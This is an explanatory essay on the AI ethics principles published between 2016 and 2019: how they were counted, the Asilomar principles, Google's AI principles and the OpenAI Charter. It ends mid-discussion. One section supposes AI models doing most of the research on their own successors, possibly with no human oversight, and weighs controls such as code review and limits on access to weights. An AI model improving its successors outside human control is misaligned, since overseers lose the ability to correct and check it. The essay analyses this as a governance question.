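# The AI ethics principles of 2016–2019 and how the AI safety community regarded them

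## What AI ethics principles are, and the wave of 2016–2019

AI ethics principles are short, general statements about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, for example that systems should treat people fairly, that someone should answer for the harm the systems cause, or that developers should protect privacy. Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional societies and research institutes published dozens of lists of such principles, in documents ranging from single web pages to long reports. A principle document is any published list of these principles that is meant as guidance on building or using AI and has no legal force of its own.

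Such a document is one of several governance levers, or means of influencing how AI develops. Others include standards, audits and laws. The made-up examples below show how they differ by putting the same privacy rule in each form.

| Form | The privacy rule in that form | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "AI systems should respect people's privacy." | Critics can complain. Nobody has to act. |
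| Standard | "Run the extraction test in Annex B on every trained model and record how many personal records it reproduces." | The developer fails to get a certificate, or loses it. |
| Professional code | "A member shall not train a model on personal data that people gave for another purpose." | The professional body can reprimand or expel the member. |
| Voluntary commitment with a threshold | "We will not release a model that reproduces more than one personal record per 100,000 test prompts." | The company holds back the model, or visibly breaks its word. |
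| Law | "A provider that processes personal data without a lawful ground shall pay a fine." | A regulator investigates and a court can enforce the fine. |

The principle lets an engineer justify keeping users' conversations for either thirty days or three hundred. The standard gives her something to measure, but no one has to adopt a standard unless a customer or a statute requires it. A professional code applies to the individual engineer but not to her employer. The threshold is precise enough for outsiders to tell when the company has violated it, provided the company publishes its test results, but the company can rewrite the threshold the next year. Of these, only the law is backed by an authority that can compel compliance.

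Real documents can fit more than one of these categories. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, sorts its entries into recommendations, voluntary commitments and binding agreements. The binding agreements include Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, but also, oddly, an external advisory council that Google announced the same year. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), an assessment of the inventory for AlgorithmWatch, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 documents.

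Several scholars call all of these documents soft law. Strictly, soft law means agreed rules that are not legally binding but that states or firms face some expectation to follow. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of the guidelines then in existence, used the term loosely for all of them. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) used it in much the same way and applied it to 98% of its 200 documents. Under the strict definition, a text that dozens of governments have adopted qualifies, but a company's list of its own values hardly does, since nobody outside the company agreed to it.

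### Four functions

People publish principles for four main reasons. Principles can serve as guidance for developers, or as a commitment that others can hold the author to. They can also legitimize a concern, so that a researcher or an official can raise it without embarrassment, or lay the groundwork for something stronger by supplying text that lawmakers or diplomats can build on later.

A document can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, often for the same reason. "AI systems should respect people's privacy" gives the engineer with the conversation logs almost no guidance. But because it is so vague, forty governments can sign it, which gives legislators a starting point. A more precise principle would give the engineer more guidance but would be harder for governments to agree on. IBM described its *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* as a practical guide for designers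 and developers, so it would be unreasonable to fault it for not becoming a treaty.

How to read a document depends largely on whom it addresses. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and these are the most natural to read as commitments. Another 27 addressed several groups at once. Thirteen specified no audience, which is a weakness in a text meant as guidance, but perhaps not in one meant mainly to put a subject on the agenda.

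Whether the principles worked depends on which of their functions is being judged, and each function calls for different evidence. Evidence of guidance would be a change in what developers did. Evidence of commitment would be a case where an organization had to give something up to keep its promise. Legitimation, if it happened, would show in who was willing to discuss a subject before and after the principles appeared, and groundwork would show in the wording of later statutes and agreements.

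### The sequence of documents

The texts that later writers cite most often appeared within about three years.

- **2016.** The Partnership on AI, an association that includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, published its Tenets.
- **January 2017.** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the Asilomar AI Principles, which grew out of a conference of researchers in California. IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind issued principles of their own during the same year.
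- **2018.** Google, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Sony followed, and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published its Charter. The leaders of the G7 issued a "common vision" for AI. In November Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, proposed an ethical framework for what they called a good AI society.
- **April 2019.** An expert group that the European Commission had appointed published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.
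- **May 2019.** The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted a Recommendation on AI that contains the OECD AI Principles. The Beijing AI Principles came out in the same month.
- **June 2019.** The leaders of the G20 endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD text.

At first, companies and researchers mostly wrote their own principles, but by mid-2019 governments were agreeing on common wording. An OECD expert group worked on one such text from 2018 to February 2019, and the OECD describes the result as the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI. By the definitions in the table above, it is a principle document, since it contains no test or certificate and the countries that adopted it took on no legal duty.

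### How many documents, and how anyone knows

No registry of AI principles exists, so every count depends on the search method. The most widely circulated figures come from Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich. They started with four web pages that collected links to guidelines, which gave them 27 documents after they removed duplicates. They then searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", using a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results, and found 28 more. Following the references in those documents added 17. They continued to look for new texts until 23 April 2019 and found another 12, bringing the total to 84.

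Of the 84 documents, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 (22.6%) and government agencies 18 (21.4%). Universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies issued most of the rest. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had a document of its own in the set. The researchers read only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and acknowledged that their sample may lean towards English.

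They then coded the contents under eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, and dignity appeared less often, and solidarity came last with six. No value appeared in all 84 documents.

The documents do overlap, but less than counts of shared values imply, because each value covers several related terms. A document counted towards transparency if it mentioned explainability, disclosure or simply communication. Jobin and colleagues found that documents sharing a value disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into effect. Some of the proposed measures also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may make a system less biased, for instance, but they are hard to reconcile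 with giving people more control over their own data. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared about twenty prominent guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about three quarters of them, but only four called for certifying AI products, a demand that would have brought them closer to a standard.

Corrêa and colleagues, a team based mainly in Brazil, made the larger count. They merged two public repositories, AlgorithmWatch's inventory (167 documents) and *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (90), removed duplicates, and searched the web for more in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries. Companies and government institutions again had equal shares, at 24% each. Of the 200 documents, 56% only made recommendations to others, 24% were forms of self-regulation, and 20% proposed government regulation.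 Only 2% contained practical tools for putting their principles into practice. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

Their set is also the best evidence for a peak. Of its documents, 129 (64.5%) date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. Stanford University's annual AI Index (2021), which uses a collection maintained by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, counts 117 documents from 2015 to 2020 and calls 2018 "the clear high-water mark". That phrase refers only to technology companies, including IBM, Google and Facebook, and to various British, EU and Australian government agencies, though later accounts sometimes quote it as a finding about all principle documents.

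The three collections are not fully independent, because the same famous texts appear in all of them and one collection drew on another. The peak also does not appear in every count. AlgorithmWatch's list has about 45 entries dated 2018, about 45 dated 2019, and some twenty undated. Its dates are not always reliable, as it dates a UNESCO report on robot ethics to 2010, while Jobin and colleagues date it to 2017. All the sources support a steep rise from 2016 and either a high plateau or a peak in 2018 and 2019.

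It is also hard to say when the wave receded. If organisations published forty documents every year and a compiler stopped collecting at the end of April, the chart would show forty, forty, and then about thirteen, which would look like a collapse. Compilers also find documents late, because they rely on other people's lists and references, and new texts take time to appear in those. The count for the most recent year in any collection is therefore likely to be too low, even if the compiler kept collecting until the year ended.

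Jobin and colleagues finished their search about a month before the OECD adopted its principles, so the most cited survey omits the most influential intergovernmental text of the period. Corrêa and colleagues list the OECD principles among the documents in that survey, but this must be a mistake, because the principles are absent from the published table and had not yet been adopted. The AlgorithmWatch inventory, from which the set of 200 largely derives, was last updated in April 2020. It holds eight documents dated 2020, from less than four months of that year. At that rate, the total for 2020 would have been well below those for 2018 and 2019 but far above eight.

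Haas and Gießler correctly reported in the same month that the number of guidelines had continued to grow, but a running total can only go up, so its growth is little evidence of whether annual output was falling. Output may well have fallen after 2019, and by the beginning of 2020 the companies most likely to publish principles had mostly done so. But a chart of these collections is weak evidence of how much output fell, and even weaker evidence of why.

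### The AI safety community of those years

A small group of the people writing these principles belonged to the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2016–2019 the community's best-known organisations were the Future of Life Institute; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed; two centres at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the second of which also studied nearer-term questions; Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that paid for much of the work; and OpenAI, whose stated mission was to develop human-level AI safely. Many of these people were longtermists, meaning that they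 thought effects on the far future should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now. Concern about AI risk doesn't require longtermism, though, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about it for the sake of people already alive.

The AI safety community produced only a small share of the documents in this wave. Its entries in AlgorithmWatch's inventory include the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, along with two documents that are not lists of principles: a research agenda on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute and a multi-author report on malicious uses of AI. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the documents they reviewed by the kind of harm that had prompted them, and found that about 2% dealt chiefly with long-term dangers such as misaligned or superintelligent systems. Another 52% combined near-term and long-term concerns, but concern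 about environmental sustainability or job losses was enough to put a document in that category. The survey by Jobin and colleagues counted "safety" towards non-maleficence, one of the most common values it found, but the harms the documents addressed were mostly discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury.

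## The Asilomar AI Principles and the acceptance of AI safety as a concern

The AI safety community's best-known statement of principles, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The principles are not binding and give engineers little practical guidance. If they mattered, it was mainly because they helped legitimise concern about AI safety. Thousands of people, including some leaders in the field, signed a text that lists existential risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) alongside privacy and shared prosperity.

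Asilomar was already known for a meeting in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, gathered to decide how they could safely resume experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), which they had voluntarily suspended. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the Asilomar model, recounts that by 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, had turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines for its grants. The AI conference used the same venue and much of the same format, but no funder was ready to make grants depend on the result.

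### How the organisers drafted the list

The organisers described their procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017):

1. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
3. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
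4. At Asilomar, small breakout groups worked through the draft. Some proposed new principles or better wordings, and in several cases the groups produced rival versions of the same principle.
5. They surveyed everyone present on every version, and the final list contained only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The last step probably did a lot to shape the wording. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reported 150 participants. If all of them answered the survey, sixteen objectors were enough to block a sentence. A sentence that took sides on when human-level AI would arrive had little chance of passing, while a looser one had a better chance. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the loose wording to Gizmodo, saying of the call for "beneficial intelligence", "We hope people will interpret it in many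 ways."

The 90% rule also applied to each principle separately, so 90% support for every principle doesn't show that 90% of participants supported the whole list. Fifteen people could have rejected one principle and a different fifteen the next, and with 23 principles, every participant could have rejected at least one. It's more likely, though, that the same few sceptics objected repeatedly.

The organisers also chose who attended. The Future of Life Institute's page *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only". The institute's booklet of biographies, *Participants & Attendees* (2017), lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Peter Norvig of Google, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Elon Musk, and the OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, also attended. Attendees from the safety community included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Allan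 Dafoe and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. In *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), a short notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the centre's director said that its researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree" the principles.

The guest list extended beyond people who already worried about superintelligence. The booklet lists Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied discrimination by data-driven systems, along with the director of the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch.

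### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Under the five principles on "Research Issues", researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, funders should pay for work on keeping AI beneficial, and developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The thirteen principles on "Ethics and Values" cover mostly the same topics as other lists of the period, such as safety, transparency after a failure, privacy, human control, and widely shared benefits. They also include value alignment, meaning that highly autonomous systems should pursue goals that fit human values, and a call to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

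None of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, although fairness was among the most common themes in the other lists.

The last part, "Longer-term Issues", has five principles, and it is the part that sets the document apart from company lists.

*Capability Caution* (number 19) is the principle that, since experts disagree, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dismissing human-level AI as impossible would violate it, but being certain that it will arrive by 2030 would not, because the principle concerns only upper limits.

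*Importance* (20) states that advanced AI "could" profoundly change the course of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it with matching care and resources. The word "could" makes the principle easy to sign, because signatories accept a possibility without giving a probability.

*Risks* (21) calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to a risk's "expected impact", especially when the risk is catastrophic or existential. Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn 2017), Lin, a philosopher of technology who signed the principles, worried that this arithmetic would mislead people when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. He imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If eight billion people are alive, the expected toll is 80 deaths, which is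 a modest public-safety problem. A longtermist who also counts a trillion people who might otherwise be born gets a toll of about 10,000. Both calculations apply the principle correctly, but they would justify very different budgets.

*Recursive Self-Improvement* (22) covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid gains in quality or number. Recursive self-improvement means that a system makes a better version of itself, which then makes a better one still. Such systems must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles use "must" instead of "should", including this one and the principle on risks.

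*Common Good* (23) came almost word for word from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had proposed what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar version swaps the two halves and adds "rather than one state or organization". Bostrom attended the conference and, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact. Nine-tenths of the attendees, who included heads of research at several large companies, supported the principle. Lin, who signed, thought it was good to have it written down but expected trouble over whose ethical ideals would count.

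### Agreement on a sentence, disagreement on what follows

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles although he was, in his words, "a little bit torn". In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he agreed with the Capability Caution principle because a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But its wording bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, an idea he considered a distraction from larger and nearer problems, such as mass job loss or a terrorist turning an AI system on the public.

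Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also signed the principles, took the opposite view. In a comment that appears alongside Weld's in the Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting, he argued that people working on AI safety should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case by default.

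Yampolskiy and Weld both signed the sentence about the upper limit of AI capabilities, and neither contradicts it. But even if nobody knows that limit, deciding on priorities also requires a view of how likely superhuman AI is in the near future and what society gives up by preparing for it. Yampolskiy thought society would give up almost nothing, and that people would still be in good shape if the preparation proved unnecessary. Weld thought attention was scarce, and that time spent on superintelligence came out of the time available for unemployment. The Asilomar text takes no position on either question, and it's hard to see how the drafters could have added one and kept the support of 90% of the attendees.

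Weld had the same trouble with the principle on risks. He endorsed it happily ("How could I disagree?"), but he thought it presupposed a significant chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which he did not accept. He worried more about how much power people give a system than about how intelligent it is. His example was the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. It was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, which could not hurt anyone. This view leads to research on constraining and explaining narrow systems already in use, and he had hoped to hear more about that at the conference. He still applauded support for some research on general AI.

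### A hard case: AI that does AI research

AI companies now report that their models do a growing share of the companies' own research. The principle on recursive self-improvement seems to fit this situation closely, but whether it applies depends on how one reads it.

Suppose a developer's current model writes most of the code for its successor, runs the routine experiments and suggests some of the new ones, while human researchers choose the direction and approve the final training run. The company designed the model as a general programming assistant, so it can plausibly say that it did not design the model to improve itself. Strictly speaking, the model improves its successor, which is a different system. On this narrow reading, the principle doesn't apply to the model. It would apply only to a program deliberately built to rewrite itself, which is roughly how Gizmodo explained the idea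 in 2017.

On a broader reading, models and researchers form a loop in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. The principle covers anything that "could" lead to rapidly increasing quality, and this loop plausibly could. The principle would then cover every developer that uses its models this way, including those whose staff still make all the important decisions.

On the broader reading, the company must apply "strict safety and control measures", but it has to work out for itself what these are. They could plausibly include human review of every change a model makes to the training code, limits on the model's access to its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that define the model), and a rate of progress at which the company would stop and investigate. A company that did all of this could claim to comply, but so could one that only reviewed the code. A developer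 that let its models build their successors with no oversight would clearly violate the principle.

A critic could allege that a company had broken the principle, but to support the charge they would need to know how much of the research the models do and what controls surround them, and the company holds that information. The company could also reply that the principle never applied to it. Nobody has the job of settling the dispute because, as Gizmodo noted when the list came out, it had no provision for enforcement or updates. The lack of updates matters most here, because the phrase "designed to" would be easy to fix, but the process that produced the wording ended with the conference.

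### The legitimation argument

Since the principles can't force anyone to do anything, their influence has to come by another route. The argument for that influence has three premises:

1. Leading AI researchers signed the principles.
2. Their signatures made the dangers of advanced AI a respectable thing to worry about.
3. This respectability changed research, funding or policy.

None of these is silly, but the evidence gets thinner further down the list.

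Leading researchers signed the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Google's Jeff Dean among the signatories, and put the total at over 3,800. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017, and the institute's page for the principles now gives 5,720.

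The institute referred to the signatories in 2018 as "AI researchers and experts", but most are not AI researchers. *ACR 96* (2023), a page by the non-profit newsroom CalMatters on a Californian resolution, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers among the 5,720 signatories, which is fewer than a third. Since anyone could sign, the share of the field that signed is unknown.

Signatories also had to endorse the whole list, so someone who cared about privacy or autonomous weapons endorsed the five longer-term principles as well. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the person feared an existential catastrophe, and Weld is a documented case of a signatory who thought the danger deserved little of anyone's time. Combining the topics may also be why the list could legitimise concern about superintelligence. A separate statement on that subject would have collected fewer names in 2017, and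 the mixed list presented it alongside concerns that nobody found eccentric.

The objection that the invitees were selected applies more strongly to the conference than to the signatures. The organisers chose who attended, so agreement among nine-tenths of the attendees does not show that nine-tenths of the field agreed. Blue and Hogan complain that leading critics of the AI industry, among them Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, were absent, and that the people who attended had financial interests in AI. They cite Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the 1975 meeting, who later warned that scientists could not govern themselves in this way once corporations dominated the research.

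Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, possibly by confusing participants with early signatories, and one organisation on their list of absentees, the Distributed AI Research Institute, did not exist until 2021. The booklet also shows that Crawford and the civil-liberties groups attended. But their main complaint is still valid, because the institute's account of its procedure includes no stage at which the general public, or people whom AI systems had already harmed, could propose or reject a principle.

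The best evidence on whether the signatures made the concern respectable comes from California. Plural's *ACR 215* (2018), a record from a legislative tracking service, shows that a member of the State Assembly introduced a resolution in April 2018 to support the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. The resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly in June and the Senate in August, with no votes against. A concurrent resolution expresses an opinion and creates no legal duty, but a state legislature had formally endorsed a text that discusses superintelligence only 19 months after the conference.

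It is less clear how far the legislators took in that part of the text. In 2023 another member introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on the consent calendar, a list of measures expected to pass without debate, but it got no further than a Senate committee, and CalMatters lists it as failed. No organisation had registered support or opposition. The Assembly committee's analysis began with the public alarm about AI that year and quoted a new statement by AI researchers and executives on the risk of extinction. The analyst wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement, although the analysis also reproduces principle 21, which names "catastrophic or existential risks". Perhaps the analyst meant only that the resolution did not respond to the new statement. Even so, legislators could apparently endorse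 the Asilomar text as a general call for responsible technology, which would make their votes poor evidence that the safety community's particular worry had gained acceptance.

The new statement raises another problem for the argument. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that people could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It published the statement to create common knowledge that many experts shared this concern, so that each would know that the others knew. If Asilomar had achieved this in 2017, there would have been less need for a second attempt six years later. The new statement also used a single sentence about extinction instead of a mixed list, which makes it much harder to attribute a signature to support for something else.

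Blue and Hogan think the legitimation worked, but they regard it as a harm because, in their view, the principles won legitimacy for longtermism and drew attention away from the damage that existing systems do. Some of the principles' sharpest critics therefore agree with their promoters that the principles had this effect. This agreement is limited evidence, since both sides have a reason to think the document important, and Blue and Hogan offer no before-and-after evidence of what people were willing to discuss.

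Much of the safety research and funding that one might credit to the principles already existed. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's booklet date from the conference, so they describe the field before the principles were written. They list several safety researchers at DeepMind and a programme officer at Open Philanthropy whose job was to fund technical work on the risks of advanced AI. Amodei's entry mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out practical research problems. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions an earlier conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which together drew tens of thousands of signatures. Bostrom's book had also been a bestseller. Interest was clearly rising, and it would have produced more safety research after 2017 even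 without the principles.

Asilomar may still have accelerated the trend. Testing this would require comparing the later work and public statements of two similar groups of researchers, only one of which attended the conference. There was only one conference, and its organisers picked people who were already prominent, so what the participants did later may reflect who they were.

Blue and Hogan credit the Asilomar principles with setting the agenda for the lists that followed, which fits the timing, since most of those lists came after January 2017. But later lists do not seem to have taken up the distinctive part of Asilomar, principles 19 to 23, since hardly any of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed dealt chiefly with long-term dangers. If Asilomar influenced other organisations, it more likely encouraged them to publish a list than to adopt those five principles.

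The most prominent later use of the Asilomar principles was by their own publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which has since moved on to demanding binding law. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter, signed by more than 31,000 people, that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In it, the institute quoted the principle on importance and complained that developers were not planning with the care the principle requires. The principle served in a small way as a commitment, because the institute could accuse leaders of the field of ignoring a sentence they had endorsed. This is little evidence of how much weight the principles carried with anyone else.

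In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference's secretariat afterwards adopted *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The Asilomar name and format evidently still have prestige, though some of it comes from the biologists who met there in 1975.

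## Company charters as promises, and the charge of ethics washing

The people who signed the Asilomar principles mostly endorsed rules for a field that none of them controlled. A company decides what it builds and to whom it sells, so it can use its published principles to make a promise, and outsiders can ask how far to rely on that promise.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can expect the author to keep even after keeping it has become expensive. Four conditions make a promise credible:

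1. It has a specific trigger, so that everyone can tell when it applies.
2. Outsiders can observe whether the author does what it promised.
3. Breaking it costs the author something, such as money, staff or customers.
4. Someone other than the author can enforce it, by ruling that the author broke it and imposing the cost.

"We take safety seriously" doesn't specify when a company must act, give outsiders a way to check whether it did, or set a penalty outside the company's control. A laboratory could instead promise to publish the results of a named test within thirty days of every release, and put $10 million in an account that an outside auditor will give to charity if the results don't appear.

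The laboratory would break even this promise if it gained enough by doing so. A company that thinks only of money will keep its word when the expected loss from a breach is greater than the gain. The expected loss is the probability that someone notices the breach and acts on it, multiplied by the loss that follows. If the chance is one in five and the loss is $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, enough to deter a breach that gains $15 million but not one that gains $50 million. Vague triggers and hidden conduct reduce the probability, and the lack of an enforcer usually reduces the loss as well.

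None of this measures sincerity. Managers may keep a vague promise for years because they believe in it, but managers change, and outsiders can't tell how long the promise will last.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google wrote its AI principles during a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. The employees' letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract.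 Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

The employees therefore won their main demand before Google had published any principles for them to cite, so the retreat from Maven can't be evidence that the principles bound the company. It is evidence that a company listens when staff it can't easily replace start to leave.

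Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", as quoted in Coldewey (2018), *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. Seven of them are objectives, listed in Digital Watch's *Google outlines AI principles*. AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with these principles.

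These objectives set no thresholds for action. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches 1% of one group and 3% of another. Google's published objective sets no gap at which the company would withhold the product, so either releasing or withholding it would be consistent with the objective. The accountability objective is slightly easier to check. 9to5Google (2018) reported that users could give feedback and expect explanations, and an outsider can at least see whether a feedback channel exists. When deciding whether to make a technology available, Google would consider its purpose, uniqueness and scale and the extent of the company's own involvement, according to AGORA's *Google AI Principles*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. Since no single factor is decisive, these criteria could support almost any decision.

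The more promising part was a separate list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons whose primary purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- uses that contravene international law and human rights.

The phrase "overall harm" leaves Google to weigh the benefits against the harms itself. The ban on surveillance depends on norms that governments disagree about, and a company could argue that a practice is acceptable because many states engage in it. International law is a firmer test because courts rule on it, but most of its rules bind states, not their suppliers.

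The ban on weapons comes closest to specifying what would violate it. A contract to build a missile's guidance system would clearly break it. Maven is a harder case. Its software sorts drone footage by identifying vehicles and people, and a commander can use the results to choose targets. A strict reading of the pledge would have permitted Maven, the contract that led Google to write it, because the software's primary purpose is to analyse images, while a broader reading that counts foreseeable use would have ruled it out. Google did not let an outside judge decide such cases, and it said it would keep working with militaries.

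Outsiders would have struggled to detect a breach of Google's pledge, because companies and defence ministries often keep the details of their contracts confidential. Google's employees were better placed to notice one, and they had shown that they could harm the company by leaving. They came closest to enforcing the pledge, although they had no formal power over it.

In October 2018 Google publicly withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

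In *Google 的AI*, the Chinese version of the announcement, Pichai (2018) also wrote that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of four applications it would not pursue. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that all four had still been on the page on 30 January.

The replacement is a section on "responsible development and deployment". According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), Google now undertakes to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2018 the reference to human rights helped define which uses Google would refuse, whereas in 2025 it describes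 a goal for the company's own procedures. It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise of appropriate oversight than whether it has broken a ban, which a single contract can violate.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. That is a good reason to revise AI rules in general but a weak one for dropping the rule against weapons, since a weapon built to injure people serves the same purpose however capable its software is. Their other argument, that democracies should lead in AI development, is more relevant, because someone who accepts it may think that refusing to arm democratic governments does harm. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's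 inauguration. The timing fits a political explanation, but it also fits a commercial one, as military demand for AI was growing under both Biden and Trump.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a page of commitments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its main promises differ widely in how well they meet the first three conditions.

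| Promise in the Charter | Trigger | What outsiders could see | What a breach would cost OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | OpenAI gains such influence | Prices, access and uses, but people will disagree about who benefits | Reputation |
| Act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest | None; it always applies | Little, unless the company or a court discloses them | Reputation, perhaps staff |
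| Do the research needed to make AGI safe | None; it always applies | Published research and staff departures | Reputation, perhaps staff |
| Stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | OpenAI judges that such a project is close | A great deal, since OpenAI could hardly hide that it had stopped competing | Reputation, while keeping the promise could cost it the business |
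| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | None; it always applies | Published models and test results | It would lose customers, which is reason enough to keep the promise |
| Share research, though less of it as safety concerns grow | None | The number of papers | Nothing, because publishing less is not a breach |

The promise about conflicts of interest shows why it matters whether outsiders can observe a company's conduct. *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct, revealed the outside holdings of several of its leaders. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company that cites press reports of a court filing, chief executive Sam Altman has stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such holdings don't prove a breach, since a company can manage a conflict by keeping the person out of the decision, but the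 public learned enough to raise the question only through the lawsuit.

OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is the most unusual promise in any of the well-known lists. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

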